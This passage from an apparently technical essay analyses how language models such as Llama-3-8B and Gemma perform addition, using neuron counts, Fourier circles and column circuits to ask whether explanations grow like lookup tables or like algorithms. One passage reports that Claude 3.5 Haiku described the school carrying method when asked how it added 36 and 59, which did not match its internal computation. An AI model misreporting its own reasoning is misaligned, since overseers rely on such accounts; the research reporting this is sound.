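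If a short label is enough to describe a neuron, there is no need to list all its weights. For addition, the five types allow roughly 5,000 labels, so one label takes about 12 bits. Nikankin and colleagues' example addition neurons have two or three labels each. At that rate, labels for all 3,200 neurons would take about 100,000 bits, roughly an eighth of the smaller table.

| Unit | Heuristic neurons for addition | Table, operands up to 300 | Table, operands and sum up to 1,000 |
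|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, or table entries | 3,200 | 90,601 | 501,501 |
| Weights, or bits in the table | 39 million | 0.84 million | 5.0 million |
| Bits in the labels, or in the table | about 0.1 million | 0.84 million | 5.0 million |

Whether the heuristics are smaller than the table depends on the unit. They are smaller in neurons and in labels but much larger in weights, and none of these units is clearly the right one. The weights describe the neurons completely, but they also cover what those neurons do outside arithmetic, so 39 million weights overstates the share that arithmetic uses. The labels omit how strongly each neuron pushes the model toward each answer, and no one has shown that they alone would reproduce the model's sums. A complete explanation would probably need more than 0.1 million bits.

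The neurons also have plenty of room for memorisation. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the weights of 19 neurons could hold the smaller table. At Song and Ye's lower figure of 0.785 bits, it would take 87. Both figures come from whole networks that did nothing except memorise, so they are only a rough guide here. Still, a low number of neurons per question can't rule out a stored table. The patterns that make the neurons fire are better evidence against one. A neuron that responds to every answer between 150 and 180 is useful for thousands of questions, most of which have no entry in common.

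### Why one range gives no exponent

Estimating a growth exponent requires measurements at two or more domain sizes. Nikankin and colleagues measured only one range of operands, so their count of 3,200 neurons is compatible with very different growth rates. Repeating the measurement for all additions with operands and sums up to 1,000 would make the number of questions, N, about 5.5 times as large. The count would stay at 3,200 if a fixed procedure covered all the questions. It would rise to about 3,700 if it grew like log N, to 7,500 if it grew like the square root of N, and to 17,700 if it grew in proportion to N, as a lookup table does. The second half of the model has 229,376 neurons, easily enough for even the largest of these counts.

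The types of heuristic suggest, though this is speculation until measured, that the number of neurons needed may grow with the range of inputs for some heuristics and stay fixed for others. A neuron that fires when the answer is even works just as well on larger numbers, so covering them takes no more neurons of that kind. But if each neuron covers a fixed range of, say, 30 numbers, covering three times as many possible answers takes three times as many neurons. The number of possible answers grows in proportion to the operand limit R, and N grows like R², so these neurons would have an exponent of 1/2. The exponent for the whole set would then depend on how many neurons are of each kind and on whether the ranges become wider as the numbers become larger.

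Nikankin and colleagues plot faithfulness against the number of attention heads and against the number of neurons kept in each layer. Both curves vary the size of the explanation while the range of operands stays the same, so they do not measure how size grows with range. Keeping the top 200 neurons per layer again on a wider range would not measure this either, because the total would be 3,200 by construction and the exponent would be 0.

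No published study appears to have repeated the count at several operand ranges, although *Arithmetic in the Wild* follows a much smaller set of 28 addition neurons across four ranges. The 320 neurons that Du and colleagues found, using operands and sums from 0 to 999, cannot serve as a second point because their lower count comes from different tests and cut-offs. Using it would give a local exponent of −1.3, and a negative value makes no sense for a fixed network.

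Comparing models doesn't work either, because their input ranges are too similar. Nikankin and colleagues also found a sparse set of important neurons in Llama-3-70B and in two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The older models treat only numbers up to 520 as single tokens. With operands up to 300, this limit excludes just the additions with sums above 520, leaving 87,361 of the 90,601. The two domains are so close in size that a 10 per cent difference in neuron counts would produce an exponent of 2.6.

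The models differ in many other ways too. Llama-3-8B gets 97 per cent of the additions right, while Pythia-6.9B gets 30 per cent and GPT-J gets 23 per cent. The researchers looked for circuits using only questions that a model answers correctly, so they were explaining much smaller sets of sums in the older models. The neurons also differ, since those in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J have two lists of weights instead of the three in Llama-3-8B, and those in Llama-3-70B have lists twice as long as those in Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-70B also gets 97 per cent of the additions right, but its operand range is the same, so it doesn't provide a second domain size.

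Column addition depends on separating a number into digits, but Llama-3-8B receives a number such as 226 as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model that reads one digit at a time might use a different mechanism. Because they tested only single-token numbers, their count also does not cover longer numbers, which the model has to read and write as several tokens.

### The same sums in words and code

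A domain can widen to include new formats without including larger numbers. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. On 2,520 multiplications, Llama-3-8B got 75 per cent right in symbols, 65 per cent as word problems and 97 per cent in code.

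The researchers selected the top 200 neurons per layer separately for each format, in the same 16 layers as before. For addition, 784 neurons, about a quarter of each set, appeared in all three. Three random selections of this size would be expected to have less than one neuron in common.

Combining the three sets would make the explanation appear to grow substantially, but it would repeat the error of combining circuits from narrow slices of inputs without first testing whether one of those circuits works for all the inputs. The combined set has between 4,408 and 8,032 neurons, depending on how many neurons appear in exactly two sets. Since the number of questions triples, the local exponent is between 0.29 and 0.84.

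Naganna and colleagues ran such a test, keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers and replacing the rest with their average activity. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness approached that of the full model with roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer, while multiplication and division needed more. Faithfulness fell rapidly when they removed the shared neurons instead, but changed little when they removed the same number of random neurons. This suggests that, for addition and subtraction, a new notation requires few new neurons in these layers. The test left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the count would not include any extra machinery there for reading words or code.

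The researchers also took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer repaired over 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Copying random neurons repaired almost none. The result shows that the formats represent answers in a compatible way. It is less informative about how the model computes them, because the successful run may already contain the answer by the later layers, in which case copying would just transfer it.

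Many neurons take part in all three formats without fitting the same description in each. Averaged over the four operations, only 31 per cent of the labelled shared neurons had exactly the same heuristic families in all three formats, compared with 54 per cent for addition alone. Both figures are well above chance, and partial agreement was much higher, but a family is a broad category such as "remainder of the answer".

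Even perfect agreement would not distinguish heuristics from a lookup table. A model that had memorised every sum and could extract the operands from a word problem could look up the answer in the same place as for a sum written in symbols. Its table would stay the same size as the number of formats grew. A table's size grows with an exponent of 1 only when the added questions require new answers to be stored, so widening the range of operands is the more revealing test.

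## Twenty-eight addition neurons across four input ranges

Addition neurons have been counted at several input ranges in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (May 2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues studied how the model answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". They found that it does ordinary addition, 8 + 6 = 14, and then converts 14 to February. It could in principle move six steps round a circle instead, because the months form a circle in the model's activity.

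The researchers gave the model four tasks. Three ask which weekday, month or hour comes a given number of steps after a starting point, with up to twice the cycle's length in steps (14 days, 24 months or 48 hours). The fourth is plain addition with operands from 1 to 100. They looked for the neurons behind each task separately, which gives four neuron counts from one trained network.

### Locating the sum

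A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, 4,096 of them in this model, and every layer reads the list and adds to it. Feucht and colleagues searched the list at the last token of the question for a subspace, a small set of directions, that carries the answer. Their method, distributed alignment search, works by swapping. Take "three months after January" and "one month after July", whose answers are April and August. The researchers run the model on both questions and copy the contents of the subspace from the January run into the July run:

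h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

Here h_o is the list for the July question, h_c is the list for the January question, and the columns of R are the directions in the subspace. The part of h_o outside the subspace stays the same. If the subspace carries the answer, the model should now answer the July question with April. Training adjusts R to make this happen as often as possible on 3,584 pairs of questions that the model normally gets right, and another 512 pairs test the result.

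The researchers also looked for subspaces that carry the starting point and the offset. In the weekday, month and hour tasks, they could swap either one separately just before the MLP in layer 18, with 93 to 99 per cent success. Just after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the answer instead. This suggests that the MLP does the adding. The evidence is less clear for plain addition, where swapping one operand before the MLP worked only 62 to 64 per cent of the time, although swapping the sum afterwards worked 97 per cent of the time. The location fits Naganna and colleagues' finding that, in Llama-3-8B, a simple classifier's accuracy at decoding the answer first exceeds 50 per cent at layer 19.

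At this point the subspace holds a sum that the model has not yet converted to a month. When the researchers copied the subspace's contents from "six months after August" into an addition question, the model tended to output 14. For month questions that the model had answered wrongly, the same swap still produced the correct sum 63 per cent of the time. Many of the model's errors must therefore arise later, when it converts the sum to a month.

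### Selecting the neurons

Each neuron in the MLP adds a fixed vector d to the list, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Feucht and colleagues measured how much of that vector lies in the answer subspace:

ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

The overlap ω ranges from 0, for a neuron that writes nothing to the subspace, to 1, for a neuron that writes only to it. The researchers kept neurons with an overlap above 0.4, so more than 16 per cent of the squared length of each neuron's output vector lies in the subspace. This threshold is far above the overlap of about 0.06 that a random vector would typically have with 16 directions out of 4,096.

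Of the layer's 14,336 neurons, 28 pass the test for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. The 28 addition neurons include all the weekday and month neurons and all but one of the hour neurons. Setting the 28 to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent. When the researchers kept the 28 and set every other neuron in the layer to zero, accuracy was still 86 per cent.

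### Adding 18 and 4 on several circles

The 28 neurons form six clusters. Each neuron's activity repeats as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and the neuron writes to the Fourier feature with the same period.

Feucht and colleagues illustrate this with "four hours after 18:00", for which the model has to add 18 and 4. On the circle with period 5, 18 has the same angle as 3, 216 degrees, and 4 is at 288 degrees. The two angles add up to 504 degrees, which is a full turn plus 144 degrees, the angle for 2. This matches the true sum, 22, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

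The neurons in a cluster compute this angle together. Six neurons have period 5, and each contributes a vector along its own fixed line in the plane of the circle. The vector's length depends on the two operands, and the six vectors add up to one that points at roughly the right angle. The other clusters do the same on their own circles.

Each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the list, so it can respond to both operands at once. For the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading mainly for the starting hour and the other mainly for the offset. In one of the period-5 neurons, one reading responds when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the offset is one more than a multiple of 5.

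The table follows 18 + 4 through the circles, using exact angles. The sums in the hours task run from 1 to 71, and the last column gives the number of these sums that fit that row's circle and all the circles above it.

| Period | Angle for 18 | Angle for 4 | Angle for the sum | Sums still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 35 |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 7 |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 7 |
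| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 4 |
| 50 | 129.6° | 28.8° | 158.4° | 1 |

After the first four circles, the sum could still be 2, 22, 42 or 62, and the circle with period 50 separates them. A circle with period 100 could identify the sum alone if its angles were precise enough, but neighbouring sums are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 180 degrees on the circle with period 2. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), a plain-language account from the company behind much of the research, suggests that the short periods make up for the imprecision of the long ones. An experiment supports this. When the researchers silenced only the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to answers that were off by one.

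### The counts as growth data

The growth exponent below comes from simple arithmetic on the published counts and question ranges. Feucht and colleagues do not calculate it or claim a growth rate.

| Task | Pairs of inputs (N) | Largest sum | Directions in the subspace | Neurons (S) | Local exponent from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 98 | 21 | 8 | 15 | |
| Months | 288 | 36 | 8 | 16 | 0.06 |
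| Hours | 1,152 | 71 | 16 | 26 | 0.35 |
| Addition | 10,000 | 200 | 16 | 28 | 0.03 |

From weekdays to addition, the domain becomes 102 times as large while the neuron count rises from 15 to 28, which gives a local exponent of 0.13. If the count grew in proportion to N, as in a lookup table, addition would need about 1,530 neurons. Growth in proportion to the square root of N would give 152, and growth in proportion to log N would give 30, close to the actual 28.

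The circles could explain this slow growth. Telling larger sums apart requires neurons with longer periods, but the neurons with short periods work for any sum. The neurons that pass the cut-off for addition but not for weekdays or months all have longer periods, and the two with period 100 pass only for addition. In the decimal pattern, each tenfold increase in the range requires only three new periods, although the number of pairs grows a hundredfold.

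As with the 3,200 heuristic neurons, the low count alone cannot rule out a stored table, because the 28 neurons have enough weights to hold all 10,000 sums. Their periodic firing is better evidence against a table.

### Subspace size, cut-off and accuracy

Ten of the thirteen extra neurons appear in the step from months to hours, where the subspace also grows from 8 directions to 16. A larger subspace gives neurons more directions to overlap with, so it could raise the neuron count even if the model used the same neurons for both tasks.

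The sizes come from the search procedure, in which Feucht and colleagues tried up to 8 directions for every task and went on to 16 only where the success rate had not passed 90 per cent. Some of the difference may still be real. Each circle takes two directions, except the one for period 2, which takes one, so all six periods take 11 directions and cannot fit into 8. Hours and addition may have needed more directions because they need more circles. But the month subspace may also have been too small, because swapping the answer at layer 18 worked only 85 per cent of the time for months, compared with 94 to 98 per cent for the other tasks. Repeating the search with 16 directions for all four tasks would show how much of the difference remains.

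Hours and addition make a fairer comparison, since both have 16 directions. The addition domain is 8.7 times as large as the hours domain. With a lookup table, the neuron count would rise from 26 to 226. Square-root growth would bring it to 77, and logarithmic growth to 34. The actual count rises only to 28. Two of the three addition neurons missing from the hours set have period 100, which is unnecessary for hours because their sums stop at 71.

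The 0.4 cut-off is arbitrary, because the researchers picked it by eye from the addition results, but only a large error would change the conclusion. If it wrongly excluded ten addition neurons and no weekday neurons, the exponent from weekdays to addition would be 0.20. If weekdays used all 28 neurons, the exponent would be 0. An exponent of 1/2 would require more than five times as many addition neurons as the researchers found.

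Accuracy also differs between the tasks. The model gets 71 per cent of the weekday questions right, 65 per cent of the month questions, 71 per cent of the hour questions and 97 per cent of the additions. Counting only the pairs it gets right leaves the exponent at 0.13. Faithfulness differs too. Keeping only the 28 neurons in layer 18 preserved 98 per cent of the model's accuracy on weekdays within one cycle, but 87 per cent on hours within one cycle and 91 per cent on addition. This difference is harder to correct for, because the researchers tested all 28 neurons on every task. They did not test the sets of 15, 16 and 26 on their own, so nobody has shown that 15 neurons are enough for weekdays.

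The four domains differ in more than size. The cyclic tasks involve words, and the model has to convert each sum into a weekday, month or hour. The researchers did not analyse how it does this, so the counts leave out a step that plain addition does not need. A cleaner experiment would use addition alone, with operand limits such as 10, 30 and 100, and fix the subspace size and target faithfulness.

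### What the 28 neurons leave out

The drop from 95 to 86 per cent when only the 28 neurons remain comes mostly from additions in which both operands are large. Feucht and colleagues suggest that their cut-off excluded some neurons with long periods. If so, the count of addition neurons is too low, and the exponent probably is too.

Another reason to expect missing parts is that all six periods divide 100 exactly, so 22 and 122 have the same angle on every circle. About half of the additions have a sum above 100, and the model gets most of them right, so something else must supply the hundreds digit. A circle with period 200 would supply it, but the researchers searched only for periods up to 150. When they copied the sum 14 from a month question into an addition question, the probabilities of 14 and 114 both rose. They suggest that the model never represents the hundreds digit in month questions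 because the sums are too small to need one.

The weekday count may be too low for a similar reason. The weekday subspace overlaps mainly with periods 2, 5 and 10, and the sums 3 and 13 have the same angle on each of those circles even though they lead to different weekdays. The model gets 88 per cent of the questions with sums from 8 to 14 right, so it must have another way of separating such sums. Adding the missing neurons to the weekday count would lower the exponent, while adding those missing from the addition count would raise it.

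In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) extended the month task to sums of up to 96. The model answered every question correctly for sums up to 12, but only 36.3 per cent of questions overall. A little extra training on sums up to 24 raised overall accuracy to 71.9 per cent and made the circles more regular. Copying the more regular circles for the starting month and offset into the original model raised its accuracy only to 37.3 per cent, whereas copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement. The training had evidently changed something important outside those circles, which suggests that an account based only on circles is incomplete. The experiment did not copy the circles for the sum, however, so it does not directly test what the 28 neurons write.

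### Why 28 and 3,200 are compatible

The 28-neuron description covers one step in one layer. The 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found are spread over 16 layers and include later neurons that help turn the sum into an output token. In their ablation, Feucht and colleagues reduced only layer 18 and left about 215,000 neurons working in the other 15 of those layers, so they did not show that 28 neurons can add two numbers without the neurons in those other layers.

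Within a single layer, Nikankin and colleagues count 200 neurons and Feucht and colleagues count 28, partly because their selection rules differ. Nikankin and colleagues kept a fixed number, the 200 neurons with the largest effects on the answer. Feucht and colleagues kept only neurons that write strongly to the answer subspace, which can exclude neurons that affect the answer in other ways, such as by giving later layers information about one operand. The ranges also differ. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 1,000 to find their circuit, and these may require periods that sums up to 200 do not.

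The two counts therefore cannot be points on one growth curve. Both groups have released their code, so someone could check how many of the 28 neurons rank among the top 200 in layer 18.

### An algorithm or an organised set of heuristics

Individually, these neurons look like heuristic neurons. One that fires when the sum leaves a certain remainder after division by 5 would match a remainder heuristic on Nikankin and colleagues' list. Such labels are also common among the addition neurons that Naganna and colleagues found in all three question formats. Nikankin and colleagues argue that Fourier features give only a partial view of arithmetic, because the model also relies on many other patterns. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue instead that language models follow an algorithm. They propose that models represent each number as a point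 on a helix, a curve that combines circles with a straight line, and add two numbers by combining their helices.

Many neurons making small contributions could form either a general algorithm or a collection of heuristics. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), for example, describes small networks trained only on modular addition as using a majority-voting algorithm, in which the votes come from Fourier features. It matters more whether one rule explains all the contributions. One rule largely explains those of the clusters: within each period, the neurons' combined output has to point to the angle of the sum. This rule applies to every pair of operands, whereas an unorganised collection of heuristics would need a separate description for each new pattern. The same neurons also serve four tasks, so they fit the definition of a general algorithm fairly well over the ranges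 tested.

The evidence that the model follows this rule has gaps. Feucht and colleagues changed the angles to those of a different sum and found that the model's answers usually changed to match, but they had to make the circles ten times their normal size. The intervention also largely failed on some questions, such as "three months after January". Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". The 28 neurons also work less well for some phrasings. On a question about the time of a flight, accuracy fell from 39 to 20 per cent when the researchers kept only these 28 in layer 18, slightly below the 23 per cent when they removed the 28 instead.

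Even a perfect set of circles would be less general than column addition in a loop, because it needs new periods as the numbers get longer. If the decimal pattern continues, operands up to 1,000 would need three more periods. At the current average of nearly five neurons per period, that would add about 14 neurons, for a total of about 42 in this layer. The number of neurons would then grow logarithmically with the range, as in the digit table with one copy per position. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) gives some support for growth digit by digit, since it reports a separate circle for each decimal digit in Llama 3 8B. Numbers beyond 1,000 take several tokens, so the model would also need a way to carry between tokens.

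## Addition of longer numbers: one rule per digit or a new circuit per length

Making both numbers one digit longer multiplies the number of possible additions by a hundred. A network that applies one rule to every column needs few or no new parts to handle the longer numbers. If a network instead has a separate circuit for each length, its explanation has to include all of those circuits.

The table below compares these cases. It uses the 200-entry table for adding one column of digits, from the earlier comparison of four ways to add. In the third row, the network has a separate adder for each length of the longer operand. In the fourth, it has one for each ordered pair of lengths, so a three-digit number plus a five-digit number needs a different adder from a five-digit number plus a three-digit number. Each adder contains one copy of the 200-entry table per column.

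| Scheme | Entries, up to 1 digit (N = 10²) | Entries, up to 8 digits (N = 10¹⁶) | Local exponent in N | Slope against number of digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One column table in a loop | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| One copy per column | 200 | 1,600 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| Separate adder for each length | 200 | 7,200 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Separate adder for each pair of lengths | 200 | 74,400 | 0.18 | 2.8 |
| Full table of sums | 100 | 10¹⁶ | 1 | 15.5 |

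Using a separate circuit for each length is wasteful, but the number of lengths grows only like log N. If each circuit uses a column method, the size of their union grows polylogarithmically in N. A low growth exponent therefore doesn't prove that a network reuses one rule. Plotting size against the number of digits is a much better way to distinguish one reused rule from separate circuits.

### Sixty-four kinds of addition in Gemma-2-2b

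Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, looked for changes in how Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, adds numbers. They considered operands of up to nine digits and analysed 64 classes of addition, one for each pair of lengths from one to eight digits. Each prompt included two solved examples from the same class.

The model's accuracy fell as the operands became longer, but more slowly when one of them had a single digit. The model was also more accurate when the longer operand came first. Based on these patterns, the researchers divided the classes into three groups: operands of equal length, additions with one single-digit operand, and all others.

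They then used activation patching to look for a circuit in each class, scoring one attention head at a time on 1,000 pairs of additions from that class. This produced a map of head scores for each class. They correlated the maps with each other and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together.

They describe the maps as generally stable within a group but drastically different between groups. When the operands had equal length, most of the influential heads were in layers 14 to 17. When one operand had a single digit, influence peaked in the early and late layers, and more heads were involved if the second operand was longer. In the remaining groups, influence was spread through the model.

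This is reasonable evidence that the important heads change, but weak evidence that the algorithm does. The groups depend on how the two lengths compare, not on length itself. Four digits plus four and eight digits plus eight therefore belong to the same group, although the paper's abstract gives four-digit and eight-digit addition as its example of different methods. Gemma-2-2b reads each digit as a separate token, so the digits that belong in one column are at different distances when the operands differ in length. Attention heads fetch those digits, and a model could use different heads to do so while still adding the digits by the same rule.

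The experiment could not detect such a shared rule in the MLPs because the researchers patched only attention heads. They assumed that heads manipulate tokens while MLPs mainly retrieve facts. However, Nikankin and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B, MLPs do most of the arithmetic after the heads move the operands into place.

Sun and colleagues also did not report testing whether a circuit from one class works on another. That test matters because circuits for the same mechanism can look different, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for a copying task. The Gemma results also show signs of sharing. One head in the first layer and one in the last were active in every circuit, and the third group used many heads from the other two. The researchers suggest that all the longer additions use the circuit for single-digit sums, which they think may be a memorised table. That would be a clear case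 of reuse, but they did not test it.

A model could become less accurate on longer numbers while still using the same method. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), a study of 10-digit and 12-digit additions in Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models, attributes the limits of their arithmetic to noise that accumulates in their activity and is higher for longer numbers.

The study does not show how circuit size grows. It defines each circuit as the top 10 per cent of heads, so all 64 circuits are the same size, and together they can cover at most ten times as many heads as one circuit.

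### A last-digit table and a rough estimate

More direct evidence of reuse comes from Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The company's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., Transformer Circuits Thread) traces how the model computes 36 + 59. One feature responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Another path estimates the size of the sum, with features for "near 36" and "near 60" leading to one for "near 92". Together, the two paths give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

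The model does not use a separate carry step, because the estimate of 92 already includes the carry. Adding only the tens digits gives 8, which would suggest 85, but 95 is closer to 92. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which does not match what they found inside it.

The last-digit feature was also active outside two-digit sums, on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The journal was founded in 1960, and adding 36 to the year before that gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 + 9" feature with the "9 + 9" feature, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The year's other digits came partly from features for journals founded around 1960, so this is evidence that the model reuses the last-digit table, but not that it reuses a complete adder.

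A table that gives the last digit of a sum from the last digits of the two operands has 100 entries and works for whole numbers of any length. How the explanation grows then depends on how the network finds the rest of the answer. Suppose it sorts each operand into bands of five numbers and stores a rough sum for each pair of bands, calculated from the middle of each band. The rough sum is wrong by at most 4, which is accurate enough to choose between candidates that are 10 apart.

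With operands below 100, each operand has 20 bands, which makes 400 pairs of bands. The last-digit table adds 100 entries, for a total of 500, compared with 10,000 for the full table. With operands below 1,000, there are 40,000 pairs of bands and 40,100 entries in total. The local exponent is 0.95, almost as high as a lookup table's, even though the last-digit table has not grown.

Haiku may well estimate magnitudes with fewer features than this. The published example covers two-digit sums and doesn't report how many features longer sums use. Finding a reusable last-digit table doesn't establish that the explanation grows slowly with length, because the higher digits also need a reusable rule.

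Arora and colleagues looked for the same types of feature in Llama 3.1 8B, using all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found some neurons that track the last digit of the sum and others that track its tens digit.

### Separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues tested whether language models compute the digits of an answer separately. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and three-digit numbers, and chose additions with no carries. They scored each MLP neuron by how well its activity distinguished the digit pairs in a given column. For example, a neuron that behaved similarly on 157 + 431 and 767 + 211 might be involved in adding 7 and 1 in the units column. The neurons with high scores for a column formed its candidate circuit.

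The circuits were tested by swapping activity between questions. For example, the model computes 347 + 231 = 578, but its units circuit receives the activity from 261 + 512 = 773. If that circuit handles only the units digit, the answer should change to 573.

In Llama 3 8B, the interventions changed the model's top answer to the intended mixture in 51 per cent of cases for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. Swapping the hundreds circuit raised the average probability of the intended answer from 0.23 to 45.79 per cent. However, the circuits are not perfectly separate. Swapping the units circuit also raised the probability of answers in which both the units and tens digits had changed. In all three columns, 25 to 30 percentage points of probability went to numbers that did not match any combination of digits from the two answers.

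The three circuits use largely different neurons, so they resemble the scheme with one copy of the rule per column rather than a loop that reuses the same parts for every column. The size of that scheme grows in proportion to the number of digits.

No-carry additions make up about 13 per cent of all pairs of three-digit numbers. For these, 146 column entries cover all 108,900 sums: 55 digit pairs for the units, 55 for the tens and 36 for the hundreds. The other 87 per cent of pairs need a carry or a fourth answer digit.

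To test whether the circuits handle carries, the researchers copied the units activity from 347 + 415 into 347 + 231. The units digits 7 and 5 add up to 12, so a circuit that also sent the carry would change the answer from 578 to 582. Instead, 572, the answer without the carry, gained much more probability than 582. The model apparently determines carries somewhere else, so a count of neurons in the digit circuits leaves out part of any complete explanation.

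The published neuron count includes too many neurons to measure how circuit size grows with the length of the numbers. On average, 60.3 per cent of the MLP neurons in each layer, or about 8,600, belonged to one of the three addition circuits, whereas Nikankin and colleagues kept 200 per layer. The selection method picks up every neuron whose activity reflects the digits, whether or not the addition depends on it. Each digit's circuit takes up about 20 per cent of a layer, so five separate circuits would use every neuron.

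### How many digits fit in one token

Llama 3 8B treats a three-digit number as one token, so it has to compute the units, tens and hundreds of the answer in a single step. This may be why it has a circuit for each. A model with one token per digit can compute the answer one digit at a time, and it can reuse the same neurons for the next digit because a transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text.

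*Modular Arithmetic* includes a comparison with Gemma 2 9B, which uses single-digit tokens. When this model was about to write the hundreds digit, the hundreds circuit included 70 to 90 per cent of the neurons in each late layer. The tens circuit was large only in layers 28 to 31, and there was no units circuit. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model computes the digit it needs next and looks one column ahead for a carry. They did not show that the same neurons later produce the tens and units digits, which would be direct evidence for a loop.

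The number of entries needed for one step of addition can change greatly with the number of digits per token. The next table gives this number, including an incoming carry of 0 or 1, for a network that stores every pair of tokens and for one that uses a separate column table for each digit within the token.

| Digits per token | Steps for a nine-digit addition | Entries, every pair of tokens | Entries, one table per digit |
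|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 5 | 20,000 | 400 |
| 3 | 3 | 2,000,000 | 600 |

If the network repeats the same step for every token, none of these sizes increases once the numbers are longer than one token. A model with three-digit tokens and one table per digit would need 200, 400 and 600 entries for operands of one, two and three digits, and still 600 for longer ones. A researcher who counted entries only for one to three digits might therefore infer a new circuit for every digit, and would need counts for longer numbers, such as three to nine digits, to find evidence of a loop.

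If the explanation stopped growing beyond three digits, that would show that the network reuses the same step for every token, but the step could still be a memorised table of two million entries. To find out whether the step itself is general, researchers would also need to measure how the explanation grows within a token.

This calculation assumes that tokens line up with the columns. If a tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, 1,234 becomes 123 followed by 4, and 123,456 becomes 123 followed by 456. The token 123 then stands for 1,230 in the first number and 123,000 in the second. The network needs extra parts to align the operands, and these parts may vary with the lengths of the numbers even if the addition rule stays the same.

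### Small transformers trained on up to 15 digits

Parts are easier to count in networks trained only on addition. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers with three attention heads and one token per digit. For a typical answer digit, one head adds the two digits in its column. A second detects whether the column to the right produces a carry or adds up to 9, and so would pass on a carry it received. The third detects a carry two columns to the right.

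The MLP combines the ten possible digit sums, the three possible states of the neighbouring column and the two possible states of the next one, which gives 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 cases. Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP stores a digit for each case, but they did not confirm this experimentally. The attention heads had the same pattern in models for 5, 10 and 15 digits, moving one column at a time. The models compute the first answer digits by a somewhat different procedure, which the researchers did not fully work out.

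The rule has a constant size because it looks only two columns back, but this makes it wrong when a carry has to travel further. In 445 + 555, for example, the carry from the units passes through two columns that each add up to 9. If every answer digit follows the rule, the expected error rate for random additions is about 1.35 per cent at five digits, 3.6 per cent at ten and 5.7 per cent at 15. A later one-layer model of this type got 12,621 out of a million five-digit additions wrong, or 1.26 per cent. This is close to the expected rate, which supports the proposed rule if the test questions were roughly random. The rising expected error rates also mean that the rule covers a smaller share of the domain as the numbers become longer, even though its size stays the same.

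The later result comes from Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. They mostly trained models with two or three layers and included many long carries in the training data. Most of the addition models made fewer than ten errors in a million questions.

One algorithm handles carries of any length. It marks a column as certain to carry if its digits add up to 10 or more, certain not to carry if they add up to 8 or less, and uncertain if they add up to 9. An uncertain column carries only if the column to its right carries. In 555 + 448, the two left-hand columns are uncertain and the units column is certain to carry, so all three carry and the answer is 1,003. Each column has three possible labels, so the rule for combining two columns has only nine cases, which are the same everywhere in the number.

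To locate the algorithm, Quirke and colleagues counted each use of a head or an MLP at a particular token position. The table gives the counts for some of their two-layer addition models.

| Digits | Uses of heads | Uses of MLPs | Total | Total per digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 15 | 37 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 35 | 22 | 57 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 44 | 28 | 72 | 7.2 |
| 13 | 66 | 31 | 97 | 7.5 |
| 15 | 93 | 58 | 151 | 10.1 |

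From 5 to 13 digits, the total grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of digits, which is a local exponent of 0.03 in N. The accurate two-layer models as a whole fit this pattern less closely. A second five-digit model has 46 uses, or 9.2 per digit, and the count for 15 digits is well above the trend. Training differences could account for some of this variation, since each row is a different network.

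Each of these models has only six heads and two MLPs. The total rises because the network uses them at more positions, since each digit added to the operands adds a digit to the answer. Counting distinct heads and MLPs would give a size of eight at every length, while counting each use gives about seven per digit. The first count corresponds to the looped column table and the second to the version with one copy per column, although both describe the same networks.

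In one six-digit model that has been mapped, the same two attention heads add the digit pairs in all six columns, which supports the interpretation that models reuse parts across columns. But the totals count an MLP as one part however many of its neurons are active, so they would not reveal neurons used for only one column.

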